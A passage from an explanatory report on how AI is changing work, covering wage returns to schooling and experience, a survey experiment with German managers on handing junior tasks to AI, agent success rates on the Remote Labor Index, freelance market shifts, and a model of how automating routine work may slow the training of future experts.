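The last row means that pay rises less with each further year for people with 25 years' experience. They still gained roughly 2.4 log points on people just starting, when the changes are added up over a whole career. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that practical judgement has become more valuable, while some older workers' experience is in methods that AI has replaced. Studies of earlier technologies found similar losses among older workers.

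The fall in the return to schooling is more reliable than the results on experience. It appears in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and there is no similar fall when the test is repeated with the start of the pandemic as the date of the change. With a different index of exposure, the return to schooling still falls, by 0.42 log points, but most of the early-career gain from experience disappears. The late-career result is also doubtful, because the return to experience may already have been shifting before 2022.

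Who gets hired could also affect these figures. If firms now take on only the most promising beginners, the average pay of workers with little experience changes even if nobody gets a raise. The measure of experience is also crude, because it counts all the years since someone left school, including any spent unemployed or in another trade.

### Which junior tasks managers would give to AI

Young workers usually do simpler tasks, so employment records can't easily separate the effects of age and task. Rost and Stephany (2026) separated them with an experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* Managers at 1,435 German firms imagined needing more capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. Some, chosen at random, read about standardised work, such as data maintenance and simple research. The others read about work that needed judgement and knowledge of the context, such as interpreting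 information or answering complicated customer enquiries.

The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standardised work and about 0.54 points lower for complex work. They rated the importance of having a person review AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and slightly higher for complex work.

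This experiment is probably the clearest evidence that simple office tasks are easier to hand to a machine, because the worker's age and the firm's need were the same in both versions. But the complex version differed from the simple one in several ways at once, so we can't tell whether judgement, context or the lack of a fixed procedure made managers hesitate. The experiment also didn't vary the number of tasks in the job.

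Before reading either description, most of the managers had said they expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years.

| | Expect less hiring | Expect more hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employees | 31% | 5.5% |
| Experienced employees | 25% | 10% |

More managers expected to reduce hiring of experienced workers than to increase it, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more of them to supervise AI. Experienced workers seem somewhat better protected than beginners, but demand for them may not grow.

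These answers are about intentions, and managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among firms whose sales had fallen and were expected to fall further, 42% said AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose sales were neither steadily falling nor steadily rising.

### Expert work that is easy to check

The managers' distinction between simple and complex work doesn't explain some of AI's major successes. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Few people have the training to attempt such a problem, and experienced mathematicians rely on a hard-to-explain sense of which ideas are promising. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a language that lets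 a computer check every step.

AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programming takes years to learn, but a programmer can test whether code does what it should by running it.

In both kinds of work, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A machine can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes, so developers don't need thousands of recordings of an expert at work. The machine may find a method that no expert uses, much as a redesigned factory process can do without the craft it replaces. Workers' tacit knowledge of how to find the answer therefore gives them little protection from automation.

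A toolmaker can check a die by seeing whether it makes good parts. But each attempt uses steel and hours of machine time, so learning from thousands of failures would be too expensive unless a computer could simulate the cutting accurately. A lawyer's advice on a contract may go untested for years, and even then it may be unclear whether better advice would have changed the outcome.

Expert jobs also include tasks whose results are hard to check. A program can pass every test and still be wrong for the customer, and somebody has to decide which theorem is worth proving. Whether these tasks keep as many programmers employed depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. The poor job market for computer science graduates suggests that demand hasn't yet grown enough to help beginners.

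### From single tasks to whole projects

A job with many connected tasks has usually been safer than a narrow job because a machine could do only some of the tasks. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI can do all of them. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

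Such a jump can come from a gradual improvement in ability. In the O-ring model, every step of a project has to succeed. If a project has ten steps, an agent that gets each step right 69% of the time completes about 2.5% of projects, while one that does so 92% of the time completes over 40%. As Demirer and colleagues predicted, having many steps can protect a worker for a long time and then quite quickly stop protecting them.

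An AI agent that fails more often than it succeeds can already be worth trying if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and the client's time is worth $50 an hour. The client can try the AI first, check the result, and hire the freelancer if it isn't good enough.

| Success rate | One hour to check | Six hours to check |
|---|---|---|
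| 2.5% | Client loses $58 on average | Client loses $308 |
| 41.3% | Client saves $137 | Client loses $114 |

If checking takes one hour, trying AI first is worthwhile when it succeeds in more than 14% of projects, but if checking takes six hours, that threshold rises to 64%.

Freelance projects suit automation well. A client who hires a freelancer has already described the work to a stranger, agreed what counts as finished, and separated the project from everything else the business does. As with the shirt packer, the employer has already done much of the work of dividing up the job, so a project may be easy to hand over as a whole even if it contains many tasks.

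Most employees' jobs aren't like that. An office manager who writes a report also knows which figures the director distrusts and what mistakes were in the last report. The 41.3% is therefore not the share of remote jobs that AI could take over. It does suggest that having many tasks in a job offers less protection than it used to, and that ties to particular people, past decisions and legal responsibilities offer more.

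Chin and colleagues compared 63 kinds of freelance work on Upwork between early 2023 and late 2025. Of these, 43 fitted a pattern of simple replacement, in which work that people often did with ChatGPT lost share of job postings and other work gained share. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Video and animation gained share.

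The other 20 kinds of work didn't fit this pattern, and six gained share even though people used ChatGPT heavily for them. Clients may have wanted more of this work once part of it became cheap.

Pairs of tasks that had been rare before generative AI made up 8.4% of all pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in other postings. Nearly all these rare pairs joined tasks that had each been common before. For example, a client might now ask one person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add moving graphics.

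Freelancers on AI-related projects worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days than those on similar projects, but the hourly rates offered were only about 1.5% higher. The data on combinations of tasks end in 2025, when AI agents could complete very few projects alone, and the same clients might now give the whole combination to an AI agent.

### How beginners become experts

People often learn a job by doing its simple tasks. A junior lawyer who reads hundreds of contracts starts to notice which clauses cause trouble, and hears from a senior colleague why one of them matters. If the firm uses AI to read the contracts instead, it saves a salary today but may have nobody to replace the senior lawyer in twenty years.

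In Ide's model of this problem, people are novices in the first half of their careers and experts in the second. Each novice works for one expert, does routine tasks, and picks up that expert's tacit knowledge. The best experts take on several novices each, so their methods spread and the next generation is more skilled than the last.

Suppose the best experts in a trade have a skill of 10, the others have a skill of 6, and novices eventually become as skilled as the expert they work for. If eight of ten novices work for the best experts and two work for the others, their average skill as experts will be 9.2. If a machine then takes over half the routine work, the best experts need only four novices, and the other six work for less skilled experts. The average skill of the next generation falls to 7.6, even though all ten novices found jobs.

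Output still rises at first, because the machine is more productive than the novices and because less skilled experts can now find people to work for them. The harm comes later, as the best methods spread more slowly. Employment figures could therefore look healthy while the trade loses knowledge.

Learning from the best experts would raise novices' later earnings, but novices have little money to pay for it. Borrowing is hard because banks can't repossess what someone has learned if the loan goes unpaid. In Ide's model, novices can accept low wages but not negative ones. They do routine work in exchange for training, and automation makes that work less valuable. The best experts therefore take on fewer novices than would be good for the economy as a whole.

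But if the machine lets the best experts run twice as many projects, they need eight novices again and no training places are lost. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, perhaps because there is a limit to how much work one expert can supervise. Much also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. A junior lawyer who no longer formats documents probably misses no important training and can use the time better.

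The evidence for this loss of learning is so far indirect. The payroll records show that firms are hiring fewer beginners in exposed occupations, but not who trains those they do hire. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Earlier shocks provide better evidence. People who start work in a weak job market, or at a different kind of firm because large employers are hiring less, can have different earnings and skills for years afterwards.

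AI may also make up for some of the teaching it removes, as the customer-support tool seems to have done. But that tool helped people who already had the job, and it can't help beginners who aren't hired.

To test Ide's model properly, researchers would need to follow people who missed a place with a leading expert because of AI, and compare their skills with those of people who got one. ChatGPT is four years old, so most people affected haven't yet had time to become experts.
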